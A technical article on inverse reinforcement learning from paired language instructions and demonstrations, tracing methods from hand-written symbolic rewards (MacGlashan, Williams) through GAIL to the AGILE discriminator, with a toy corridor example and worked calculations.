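# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Paired Language Instructions and Demonstrations

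## Instructions, demonstrations and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning from paired language instructions and demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods for building agents, such as household robots, that follow natural-language instructions. The training data pair each instruction with a recording of behavior that carries it out. From these pairs, the methods learn a reward function that scores how well a behavior carries out an instruction. An agent then trains on that score, often in an environment with no demonstrations. This work dates back at least to 2015, when James MacGlashan and colleagues learned rewards composed of hand-designed symbols. More recently, *Masked IRL* (2025) learns its reward from the same kind of pairs with the help of a large language model.

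An engineer could in principle write the score by hand, but this is hard even for a single familiar task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving well, which means trading off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and the number of lane changes. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could state the weights. Writing the score is harder still when the tasks are given in language. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, point out that rewarding an agent for following instructions requires a full interpreter of the instruction language, one that can check any sentence against any state of the world. Their instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks" has a great many correct outcomes, because the L can be in different places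 and orientations and irrelevant blue blocks can lie anywhere.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-conditioned robot manipulation, gives the standard form. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do in it. The environment's dynamics determine the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The agent chooses actions according to a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

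The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number attached to each step. Adding the rewards up along a trajectory, with later ones counting for less, gives the discounted return

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return.

An instruction $c$ is an additional input to both the policy, $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, and the reward, $r(s, a, c)$, which is called an instruction-conditioned reward. Each example in the data pairs an instruction with a demonstration, which is a trajectory that carries out the instruction. Some methods use less than the full trajectory. Bahdanau and colleagues keep only the final state of a completed task, so their examples show the finished arrangement but not how it was built.

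A toy example can illustrate these terms. A corridor has five cells in a row, with a red door at the left end (cell 1) and a blue door at the right end (cell 5). The agent starts in cell 3 and takes four steps per episode, each either left or right. A step into an end wall leaves it in place. Each of the two instructions has one demonstration, which is four steps left for "go to the red door" and four steps right for "go to the blue door".

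Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that ends at the named door and 0 for any other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. For the instruction "go to the red door", the demonstrated walk receives rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44. An agent that takes one step the wrong way before turning back reaches the door only on its last step and gets a return of 0.73, while an agent that walks to the blue door gets 0.

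### Copying the demonstrator or learning the reward

The simplest use of such data is behavioral cloning, supervised training of a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, states the usual loss, which in the present notation is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)\right].$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the policy assigns high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. It uses no reward and does not require the agent to act in the environment.

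Cloning is unreliable in states that the demonstrations don't cover. In the corridor, the demonstration for "go to the red door" visits cells 3, 2 and 1. If the agent slips into cell 4, the data contain no action for that cell under that instruction, and the policy may do anything. In longer tasks, one small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where a larger error becomes likely. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute the large amounts of data that cloning tends to need to these compounding errors. For the same reason, *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running.

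The other use of the data is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): infer a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal, then train a policy on that reward. Formally, given demonstrations from an expert policy $\pi_E$, the task is to find an $r$ such that

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The argument for inferring a reward first, instead of learning a policy directly, is that the reward may be simpler than the policy. Abbeel and Ng note that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

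*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to instructions. Suppose an agent in a house receives the command "go to the fruit bowl". A valid reward could be a detector that fires when a fruit bowl comes into the agent's first-person view, and the same detector would work in every house. A policy for the same command has to produce a different route in each house, because the walls, the doors and the bowl are in different places. It must work out both what the words refer to and how to get there, in a single mapping from images and words to actions, and it fails if either part is wrong. With a learned reward, the words only have to specify the goal, and the agent finds the route by reinforcement learning in the new house. Bahdanau and colleagues also distinguish what an agent should do from how it should do it, and expect knowledge of what to do to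 generalize more strongly.

The argument is weaker for commands such as "turn left, walk down the hallway", which already contain the plan and leave the policy much less planning to do. Fu and colleagues deliberately left such commands out. Building the detector also takes work. Abbeel and Ng remark that a reward is often easy to state in English but hard to write as a function of states, and if the network mistakes a hat for a fruit bowl, the agent will go to the hat in every house.

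The second stage also requires running reinforcement learning in the new environment. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy is the better choice where time or safety rules this out. A robot that must work as soon as it arrives in a stranger's kitchen is one example. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) goes further and claims that the reward cannot be recovered from demonstrations alone, and that recovering it is harder than learning a policy. This objection is strongest when the agent will act only where the demonstrator acted. The fruit-bowl argument is about new houses and assumes that the agent can practice in them.

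### Why successes alone leave the reward open

The corridor example shows this impossibility. If every step has a reward of 1, whatever the instruction and whatever the agent does, every four-step walk earns 3.44. The demonstrated walks are then optimal, as IRL requires, but so are all the others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is anything other than constant, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

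Less trivial reward functions also fit the data. One gives a reward at either door, whatever the instruction. It makes both demonstrations optimal, but an agent trained on it may walk to the blue door when told to go to the red one. Another rewards reaching the left end of the corridor when the instruction is "go to the red door". It matches the true reward everywhere in this corridor but fails in one where the doors are swapped. A cloned policy can learn the same false rule, so learning a reward does not by itself prevent this error.

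Varied demonstrations remove some of this freedom. For agents whose choices include a controlled amount of randomness, Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose the environments so that a few demonstrations suffice. In the corridor, one more demonstration with the doors swapped would show whether the reward is for reaching the red door or the left end.

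Whatever the demonstrations, a learning method also needs some contrast, that is, behavior that the reward should score lower than the demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other, worse policies. Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into a loop. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, and they describe each policy by its feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$, the discounted total of every feature along its trajectories. Starting from an arbitrary policy, the algorithm solves

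$$\max_{w,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E \ \ge\ w\cdot\mu_j + t \ \text{ for every earlier policy } j, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1.$$

The algorithm finds the weights that maximize the margin $t$ by which the expert outperforms every policy found so far. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, that policy joins the list, and the loop repeats until the margin is close to zero. All-zero weights give a margin of zero, so the algorithm rejects them whenever other weights give a positive margin.

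For "go to the red door", suppose the reward has two features, one for whether a step ends at the red door and one for whether it ends at the blue door. The expert's feature expectations are (2.44, 0). If the first policy walks right, its feature expectations are (0, 2.44), and the weights (0.71, −0.71) give the widest margin, 3.45. The best policy for these weights walks left and matches the expert, so the search ends. The agent behaves correctly, but the learned reward is wrong because it penalizes the blue door and the true reward does not. This error doesn't show in the corridor, but in a building where the way to the red door led past the blue one, an agent trained on the learned reward would be penalized for passing the blue door and might take a detour. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee concerns the policy's performance and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

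Later methods get their contrast from other sources. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so it in effect compares each demonstration with everything else the agent could have done. Other methods train a classifier on explicit negative examples, which pair an instruction with behavior presented as failing to carry it out.

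The choice of negative examples matters a good deal. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a success classifier as its reward. The robot learned an odd arm movement that the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had included no failures of that kind. One remedy is to keep collecting negative examples from the agent as it learns.

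### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced for a single task with no instructions, works this way. They questioned using IRL when the aim is to act like the expert, because it takes a lot of computation to learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) that does not directly specify how the agent should act.

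Their analysis starts from the policy that results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on its output. With no restriction on the cost function, that policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. One could therefore skip the cost function and match the frequencies directly. Exact matching is useless in practice, though, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most pairs unvisited and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon replace it with a softer comparison, which a classifier called the discriminator carries out:

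$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Training the discriminator increases the first two terms by raising its output on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the expert's. The policy is trained to make the two indistinguishable by minimizing $\log D(s,a)$, which pushes the agent toward pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, favors policies that keep some randomness, measured by the entropy $H(\pi)$.

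In each iteration, the algorithm collects trajectories with the current policy, updates the discriminator on these and the expert's trajectories, and then takes a small, constrained policy step. Suppose the only task in the corridor is reaching the red door. An untrained policy wanders, so "step right in cell 4" appears only in the learner's data. $D$ rises toward 1 there, and the cost approaches zero, its maximum. "Step left in cell 2" also appears in the demonstration. If $D$ is 0.2 there, the cost is about −1.6, and the policy shifts toward stepping left.

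Many later texts reverse the labels, but the contest is the same. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) labels expert pairs 1 and learner pairs 0. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives $-\ln(1-D)$ as an example of the policy's reward, where $D$ is the probability of "expert".

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts that they had trained on the true cost function and demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the larger physics tasks, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equaled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never passed 0.6. Cloning did better on Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed roughly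 as much interaction with the environment as training the experts had taken. The tests used the same environments as the demonstrations, so they show an advantage over copying when demonstrations are scarce and interaction is easy to get, but not whether anything learned carries over to a new environment.

The discriminator may not work as a reward for training a new agent. Its output measures the difference between the expert and the current learner, so once the learner has caught up, the best possible discriminator returns ½ on every state-action pair the two visit. A new agent trained on that output would receive a constant reward. In practice, training stops before this point and the discriminator keeps some information, but Fu and colleagues note that nothing guarantees expert-like behavior from an agent trained on it in a new environment. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a later variant, restructures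 the discriminator so that researchers can extract a reusable reward from it.

GAIL also has to be modified to handle instructions. If unmodified GAIL is trained on the two corridor demonstrations pooled together, a policy that ignores the instructions, chooses a direction by coin toss in cell 3 and then keeps walking would reproduce the data exactly. A discriminator that receives only states and actions could not distinguish this policy's behavior from the demonstrations. The discriminator therefore needs the instruction as an input too, as $D(s,a,c)$, which requires choosing an instruction for each negative example.

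## Rewards built from hand-written symbols (2015–2018)

In the first systems that learned from commands paired with demonstrations, an engineer fixed the possible rewards in advance, and the system only had to work out which of them a command meant. These systems didn't need constructed negative examples, because the possible rewards didn't include a constant one and the system compared how well each reward explained a demonstration. That comparison provided the contrast that GAIL gets from its discriminator.

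In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) built the system that later work in this line extends. It translates commands into reward functions, then uses a planner to compute a policy from the reward and a model of the environment's dynamics. Earlier systems translated commands into sequences of actions, which often suit only one situation. MacGlashan and colleagues tested their system in Cleanup World, a grid of colored rooms joined by doorways, where an agent can push objects such as chairs from room to room.

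### Tasks as templates

A state of Cleanup World is a list of objects with attributes such as position and color. The engineer writes predicates, small functions that check these objects and return true or false. For example, `blockInRoom(o, r)` returns true when the movable object `o` is in room `r`, and `isYellow(o)` checks a color. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, a companion paper from 2014, show how predicates combine into a reward. The engineer writes a template with variables in place of particular objects:

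$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \texttt{blockInRoom}(?o, ?r) \text{ is true in } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. A second part of the description restricts the variables. For "take the yellow chair to the red room", the restrictions could be `isYellow(?o)` and `isRed(?r)`. In any given house, the system finds objects that satisfy them and puts these into the template, which gives an ordinary reward function.

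Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, explain why the variables matter. Suppose a system learns that "the blue room" means `room1`, the label of the blue room in the training house. If the blue and green rooms then swap places, the robot goes to the wrong one. A template that identifies the room by color sends the robot to whichever room is blue. This is the same problem as the corridor with swapped doors. Here the engineer solves it before learning begins by choosing which properties a reward can depend on.

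### Guessing the task from a demonstration

Each training example contains a command and a trajectory but no label for the task the trajectory carries out. The system uses IRL to infer the task. For each candidate reward, it calculates how an agent pursuing that reward would behave, and then how probable the recorded trajectory would be for that agent.

Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, a forerunner from the same group, give one way to do this calculation. They assume the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy, which usually picks the actions with the highest long-run value but sometimes picks worse ones. Suppose the only candidate rewards in the corridor are for reaching the red door and for reaching the blue door, and the demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time. Four steps left then have a probability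 of $0.9^4 = 0.66$ under the red-door reward and $0.1^4 = 0.0001$ under the blue-door reward, so the demonstration strongly favors the red door.

A real scene has more candidate tasks. In a house with three rooms and two chairs, the template for moving an object yields six tasks and the template for going to a room yields three more. If the agent pushes the yellow chair into the red room, the trajectory is evidence for one of these nine. But the trajectory would be the same whether the speaker identified the chair by its color or by its shape. The learner can tell which only from the words, and only over several examples.

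### Translating English into task descriptions

MacGlashan and colleagues treated the remaining problem as machine translation. Their system writes a template and its restrictions as a string of symbols, such as "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", which serves as the foreign-language sentence. It translates with IBM Model 2, a statistical model from the early 1990s that has one set of probabilities for which English word each symbol produces and another for which positions in the two sentences correspond.

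According to MacGlashan's code repository for the project, `jmacglashan/commandsToTasks`, each training example consists of a command, a template, its restrictions and a weight. The weight comes from IRL and is the probability that the template and restrictions match the command. The translation model trains on all the weighted pairs. If "yellow" appears in commands about a yellow chair, a yellow bag and a yellow room, the model learns to link the word to `isYellow`, the symbol these cases share.

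To interpret a new command $e$ in a starting state $s$, the system computes the probability of each concrete task $t$. The companion paper gives the formula

$$\Pr(t \mid e, s) \ \propto\ \sum_{l} \Pr(l \mid s)\,\Pr(t \mid s, l) \sum_{c} \Pr(c \mid s, l, t)\,\Pr(e \mid l, c),$$

where $l$ runs over the templates and $c$ over the restrictions. The last factor comes from the translation model. The others spread probability evenly over whatever the scene allows, so a chair that isn't yellow can't be the object of a description containing `isYellow`. The agent then plans for the most probable task.

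A simpler language model shows why word order matters. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues estimated only how often each word goes with each reward. They trained the model on six sentences for two tasks, taking a star to the green room and going to the green room. Given the new command "Go to green room", the model rated the going task almost 500 times as likely as the star task, and the agent carried out the command correctly. Given "Go with the star to green", it still rated the going task about 25 times as likely, because the word "go" outweighed all the others, and the agent left the star behind.

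The evidence for the full system's accuracy is mixed. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the system in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions from the one in training. According to the repository's notes, users should expect about 85% accuracy on the dataset of commands from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, but this is the model's accuracy on the same commands it was trained on.

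Arumugam and colleagues later tested IBM Model 2 on 3,047 harder commands, which ranged from single steps to tasks with several parts. It picked the right reward for only 27% of held-out commands, compared with 36% for a neural network that ignored word order and 80% for a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2015 system, because Arumugam and colleagues left out its models of tasks and behavior, which would have ruled out some unlikely readings. They also trained every model on commands already labeled with the correct reward, which is easier than inferring the reward from a demonstration. Still, the translator seems to have been a weak part of the design, since even when trained and tested on high-level commands alone, IBM Model 2 reached only 31%, against 88% for the recurrent network.

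### Parsing a sentence into a reward

The IRL step also had to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. According to the notes in MacGlashan's repository, this step was often a bottleneck. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018) removed the planner from training. Each of its demonstrations consists of two states, one before the task and one after it.

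They also replaced the translation model with a parser that builds a reward out of the parts of a sentence. Its lexicon pairs each word with a grammatical category and a piece of logic, and the categories determine how the pieces fit together. "Green block" becomes $\lambda x.\,\text{green}(x) \wedge \text{block}(x)$, a function that returns true for any object that is both green and a block. "The" picks out the object that fits such a description. A complete command might become

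$$\text{near}\big(\text{the}(\lambda x.\,\text{agent}(x)),\ \text{the}(\lambda y.\,\text{red}(y) \wedge \text{chair}(y))\big),$$

a reward of 1 for states in which the agent is near the red chair and 0 for all others. Because the pieces can nest, the parser can also handle "go to the room that the block is in", which the earlier systems could not.

During training, the parser proposes many expressions for each sentence. An expression passes if it is false before the task and true after it, and the parser's weights shift toward expressions that pass. The state before the task thus works as a negative example and rules out any expression that is always true. It doesn't rule out coincidences. If the robot moves next to a block and happens to end up in the blue room, "be in the blue room" passes as a meaning of "go near the block".

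To remedy this, Williams and colleagues showed each task in several layouts. They collected commands for 23 tasks on Mechanical Turk, showing each worker three before-and-after pairs and asking for one command that would work in all of them. After they removed incorrect and misleading commands, 2,037 remained. On held-out commands, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of commands it gets right, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.75 with two pairs per command and 0.71 with one. Without the cleaning, which also covered the test commands, the score was 0.64, so a robot taking commands from untrained users should score closer to 0.64.

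Dropping the planner made learning much faster. On a set of 50 training and 20 test commands, the parser learned in 87 seconds and scored 0.72. Two versions that planned for every proposed expression took about 7 and 13 hours and scored 0.67. The difference in score means little with so few test commands.

### What the engineer supplies

Hand-written symbols let robots learn from very few examples. Williams and colleagues taught a wheeled robot two tasks, going to the green room and moving next to the block, from six sentences and six pairs of states. The robot then correctly carried out "go to the blue room", a task absent from its training data. Much of this generalization came from the starting lexicon, which already linked the word "blue" to the symbol for blue, so the parser only had to learn that such words describe objects.

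In a similar demonstration in the companion paper from 2014, one of the authors rewarded and punished the agent's actions instead of showing it how to do the task. The agent interpreted four of the seven training commands correctly without needing the feedback. The authors attributed one of these to luck, and in the other three the scene contained only one object to move.

Another advantage was that people could read the rewards. When Williams and colleagues told the robot to get to the right of the block, they expected it to drive around the block. It pushed the block aside instead, because that was the shorter way to make the reward expression true. Nothing in the expression required the block to stay where it was. The researchers could find this omission by reading the reward, which is much harder when the reward is a neural network that returns only a score.

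The rewards also worked in a new layout without further training, because the planner only had to solve the new map. This partly answers the objection that a learned reward is useless to a robot that must act as soon as it arrives. Arumugam and colleagues used a planner that breaks tasks into subtasks, and in a large version of Cleanup World it produced a plan within one second for 90% of the tasks. An ordinary planner took more than 20 seconds on half the tasks. But both planners need an accurate model of the environment, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have.

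The main drawback is that someone must write every predicate in advance. The parser of Williams and colleagues had four spatial relations (in, near, left of and right of) and could compare objects only by size. Its vocabulary could not express "bring me the heavier box", and more demonstrations would not add the missing predicate. Language models can now do part of this work by writing rewards as program code. Another limitation is that rewards based only on final states cannot capture instructions about how the agent moves, such as Williams and colleagues' example "walk carefully along the river".

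Predicates also need a list of objects and their positions. In simulation, the program already has this list, but for the physical robot, Williams and colleagues needed a motion-capture system to track the robot and the block.

### Learned detectors in place of predicates

*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and colleagues, 2018) used video instead. People wearing head-mounted cameras and microphones moved household objects around while describing what they were doing, and speech recognition turned the narration into text. A sentence such as "the coke can is on top of the book" labelled the stretch of video in which the speaker said it. The learner was a robot arm, so it could not copy the actions of the human hands in the videos.

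Tung and colleagues kept part of the symbolic structure. A grammatical parser finds the two objects in the sentence, and ready-made detectors covering 3,000 categories locate them in the image. A small neural network replaces hand-written predicates such as "in" or "behind" and scores how well the objects' positions match the relation in the sentence. A threshold turns this score into a reward of 0 or 1.

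The negative examples come from the same videos. At the start of a demonstration, the can is usually not yet on the book, so the network trains to score the last few frames above the first few. With $S$ for the score, the penalty for a late frame $k$ and an early frame $m$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ S(m) - S(k)\big).$$

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which contradicts its description. A constant score would also bring this penalty to zero, but the network is pretrained on labeled photographs, and the threshold is trained separately as a classifier. The early frames make good negative examples because they show the same objects in the same place, so the network must rely on how the objects are arranged.

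With 14 demonstration videos, this training raised average accuracy on simulated test images from 51% to 92%. Half of the images showed the relation, so 51% is no better than guessing. Training with randomly chosen negative examples gave exactly 50%. But that version also used photographs instead of the videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples.

Tung and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on the detector's reward to put objects into containers. A reward of 0 or 1 gave the arm too little guidance. Even when that reward was perfectly accurate, training failed on tasks that took more than two steps. So they used a simulator to try many arrangements of the two objects, kept the one the detector scored highest, and gave the arm extra reward for moving the objects closer to it.

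The best policy trained this way succeeded in 88% of trials with objects it had seen in training, against 96% for an oracle trained on the true reward and the true target position. With new objects, the policy succeeded in 50% of trials and the oracle in 78%. A detector error rate of around 5%, measured on a balanced test for this kind of task, can therefore accompany a much larger drop in the success of an agent trained with that detector. The policy was tested on new objects without further training, so these trials don't show whether the detector would have been a good enough reward for training on those objects. The detector was also limited to judging one named object's position relative to another, unlike later rewards learned from images.

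## AGILE, a discriminator that judges completed instructions (2018)

Predicates and object detectors limit a reward to the properties an engineer has provided for. A single neural network can be more general if it takes an instruction and an image of the whole scene and estimates whether the scene fulfills the instruction. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trains such a network with AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), a method that adapts GAIL to instructions. A later version of the paper was titled *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*.

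AGILE learns from instructions, each paired with a goal state in which the instruction has already been carried out. The group's workshop paper, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, explains that when instructions are vague or ambiguous, it can be difficult or impossible to write a reward function or to "obtain relatable expert trajectories". For example, it is easy to find pictures of set tables, but hard to find recordings of a table being set by a robot with the same joints and motors as the one in training.

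### The training loop

The discriminator $D_\phi(c,s)$ returns the probability that state $s$ is a goal state for instruction $c$. Its positive examples come from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of instructions and goal states. Its negative examples come from a replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$, a store of states that the agent has recently passed through, each saved with the instruction the agent had at the time. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

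$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1 - D_\phi(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D_\phi(c,g)\big].$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives a high probability to one of the agent's states, and the second is large when it gives a low probability to a goal state $g$ from the dataset.

The policy $\pi_\theta$ trains by reinforcement learning to maximize

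$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\,\big[D_\phi(c,s_t) > 0.5\big]\right] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta).$$

The inner bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the agent earns a reward on every step in a state that the discriminator rates as more likely than not to be a goal state. In a 30-step episode, an agent that finishes on step 8 and then leaves everything in place earns the reward 23 times, while one that finishes on step 20 earns it 11 times. The last term keeps some randomness in the policy, as in GAIL.

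Each negative example in AGILE uses the instruction the agent was following. Suppose the agent in the two-door corridor receives the instruction "go to the red door" but walks to the blue one. The buffer then pairs the red-door instruction with a picture of the agent at the blue door, while the dataset pairs the blue-door instruction with the same picture. A discriminator that ignored the instruction could not score both correctly. This contrast becomes rarer as the agent improves, because it depends on the agent making such mistakes.

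Bahdanau and colleagues used A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. Fifteen copies trained the policy and one trained the discriminator. Each discriminator update used 256 examples, half from the dataset and half from the buffer, which held 100,000 states.

They found one further step crucial. After every update, they rescaled the weights $w_u$ leading into each unit $u$ of the discriminator so that their length never exceeded 1:

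$$w_u \leftarrow w_u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert w_u \rVert_2}\right).$$

Limits of this kind, known as regularization, restrict how sharply a network's output can change between similar inputs, which makes it harder for a discriminator to separate the two sets by memorizing details. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks, later found that explicitly regularizing the discriminator mattered only in environments at least as hard as the walking humanoid. But each of its discriminators served a single task, while AGILE's had to handle hundreds of instructions.

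### Differences from GAIL

AGILE's discriminator receives an instruction and a state, whereas GAIL's receives a state and an action and learns from complete expert trajectories. AGILE's examples show only the finished result, so the demonstrator doesn't need to have the same body as the agent or use the same actions.

GAIL trains the agent to visit states and take actions as often as the expert does, while AGILE trains it to reach any state that fulfills the instruction. Fu and colleagues do not count AGILE as inverse reinforcement learning because its objective does not correspond to matching the expert's distribution of trajectories.

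AGILE also differs from GAIL in its reward, which is 0 or 1. The first version of the paper argued that this was preferable to a "GAIL-style reward", which it defined as $\log D_\phi(c,s)$. An appendix to the final version corrects this definition. Ho and Ermon minimize $\log D$ as a cost, and their $D$ is high for the agent's examples, whereas AGILE maximizes a reward, and its $D$ is high for the expert's examples. In AGILE's notation, the GAIL-style reward is therefore $-\log(1 - D_\phi(c,s))$.

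The formula $\log D$ mainly separates bad states from worse ones, while $-\log(1-D)$ mainly separates good states from better ones. When $D$ rises from 0.01 to 0.10, $\log D$ rises from −4.6 to −2.3, while $-\log(1-D)$ rises only from 0.01 to 0.11. When $D$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, $\log D$ barely changes, while $-\log(1-D)$ doubles from 2.3 to 4.6.

The two rewards also have opposite signs, which matters when the agent's behavior affects how long an episode lasts. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that $\log D$ is always negative and so cannot give a bonus for staying alive, whereas $-\log(1-D)$ has worked well in environments that need such a bonus. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* confirmed that the sign accounts for much of the difference between them in tasks where a fall ends the episode. The sign would not have mattered in this way in AGILE's main experiments,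 where every episode lasted 30 steps. Bahdanau and colleagues had not tried the corrected reward but expected it to work, so their experiments give no reason to prefer the 0-or-1 reward to GAIL's own.

A designer could also choose a cutoff other than 0.5. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robot policies, uses a vision-language model to label attempts as successes or failures. Asking the model for a yes or no mislabeled too many failures as successes, so the method counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

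### When successes count as failures

AGILE's loss treats every state the agent reaches as a failure. This is mostly right at the start of training, when the agent wanders. As the agent learns, more of its states fulfill the instruction, and these become false negatives.

The damage can be calculated for an ideal discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced this kind of training, proved that the best possible discriminator against a fixed opponent depends only on how often each side produces an example. For a given instruction, if experts show state $s$ with frequency $p_E(s)$ and the agent's buffer contains it with frequency $p_A(s)$, then

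$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_A(s)}.$$

This value is above 0.5 only when the experts show the state more often than the agent reaches it.

Suppose two final states fulfill an instruction, one with the blocks on the left side of the room and one with them on the right. The experts' examples show each half the time. The agent has learned to build on the left, and its buffer consists of 60% left-side successes, 10% right-side successes and 30% failures. For the left-side state, the ideal discriminator returns

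$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.6} = 0.45,$$

which is below the cutoff, so the agent receives no reward for a correct result. The right-side state scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 and still earns the reward. The policy therefore moves toward building on the right until that outcome makes up more than half of the buffer and loses its reward too.

This effect would be intended in GAIL, because an agent that builds on the left more often than the experts do isn't imitating them exactly, but it is an error when the goal is to follow instructions. The error grows with the number of correct outcomes. If experts divided their examples equally among ten outcomes, a state that fills 60% of the buffer would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14.

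A real discriminator is a neural network, so it tends to give similar images similar scores rather than scoring each state independently. If it scored the left-side and right-side results alike, it would compare all the experts' examples with the 70% of the buffer that shows successes and return 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59. The agent would keep its reward, but the score would still fall as the agent improved, reaching 0.5 when the buffer contained only successes.

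AGILE addresses this with a filter that ranks the sampled agent states by the discriminator's current output, discards the highest-scored ones as probable successes, and keeps only the remaining share $\rho$ as negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues call $\rho$ the anticipated negative rate. The table applies the filter to 100 agent states from the example above, using the scores just calculated.

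| Share kept, $\rho$ | Agent states left as negatives | New ideal score for the left-side success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 left, 10 right, 30 failures | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 left, 30 failures | 0.56 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 failures | 1.00 | 1 |

The filter can restore the reward without removing every false negative. At 50%, left-side successes still make up 40% of the negatives, but that is less than their share of the experts' examples.

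Early in training, the filter discards many useful failures. If only 2 of 100 agent states are successes, a $\rho$ of 25% discards those two along with the 73 failures that look most like successes. These would probably include a block one cell away from its target, and such near misses are the most useful examples for training the discriminator. The filter also relies on the discriminator's ranking, so it works only once the discriminator scores most successes above most failures.

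Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning $\rho$ separately for each task. This is awkward because tuning requires a measure of success, and AGILE is meant for tasks where nobody has written a reward. People could judge samples of the agent's behavior instead, but they would have to do so for every value of $\rho$ tried.

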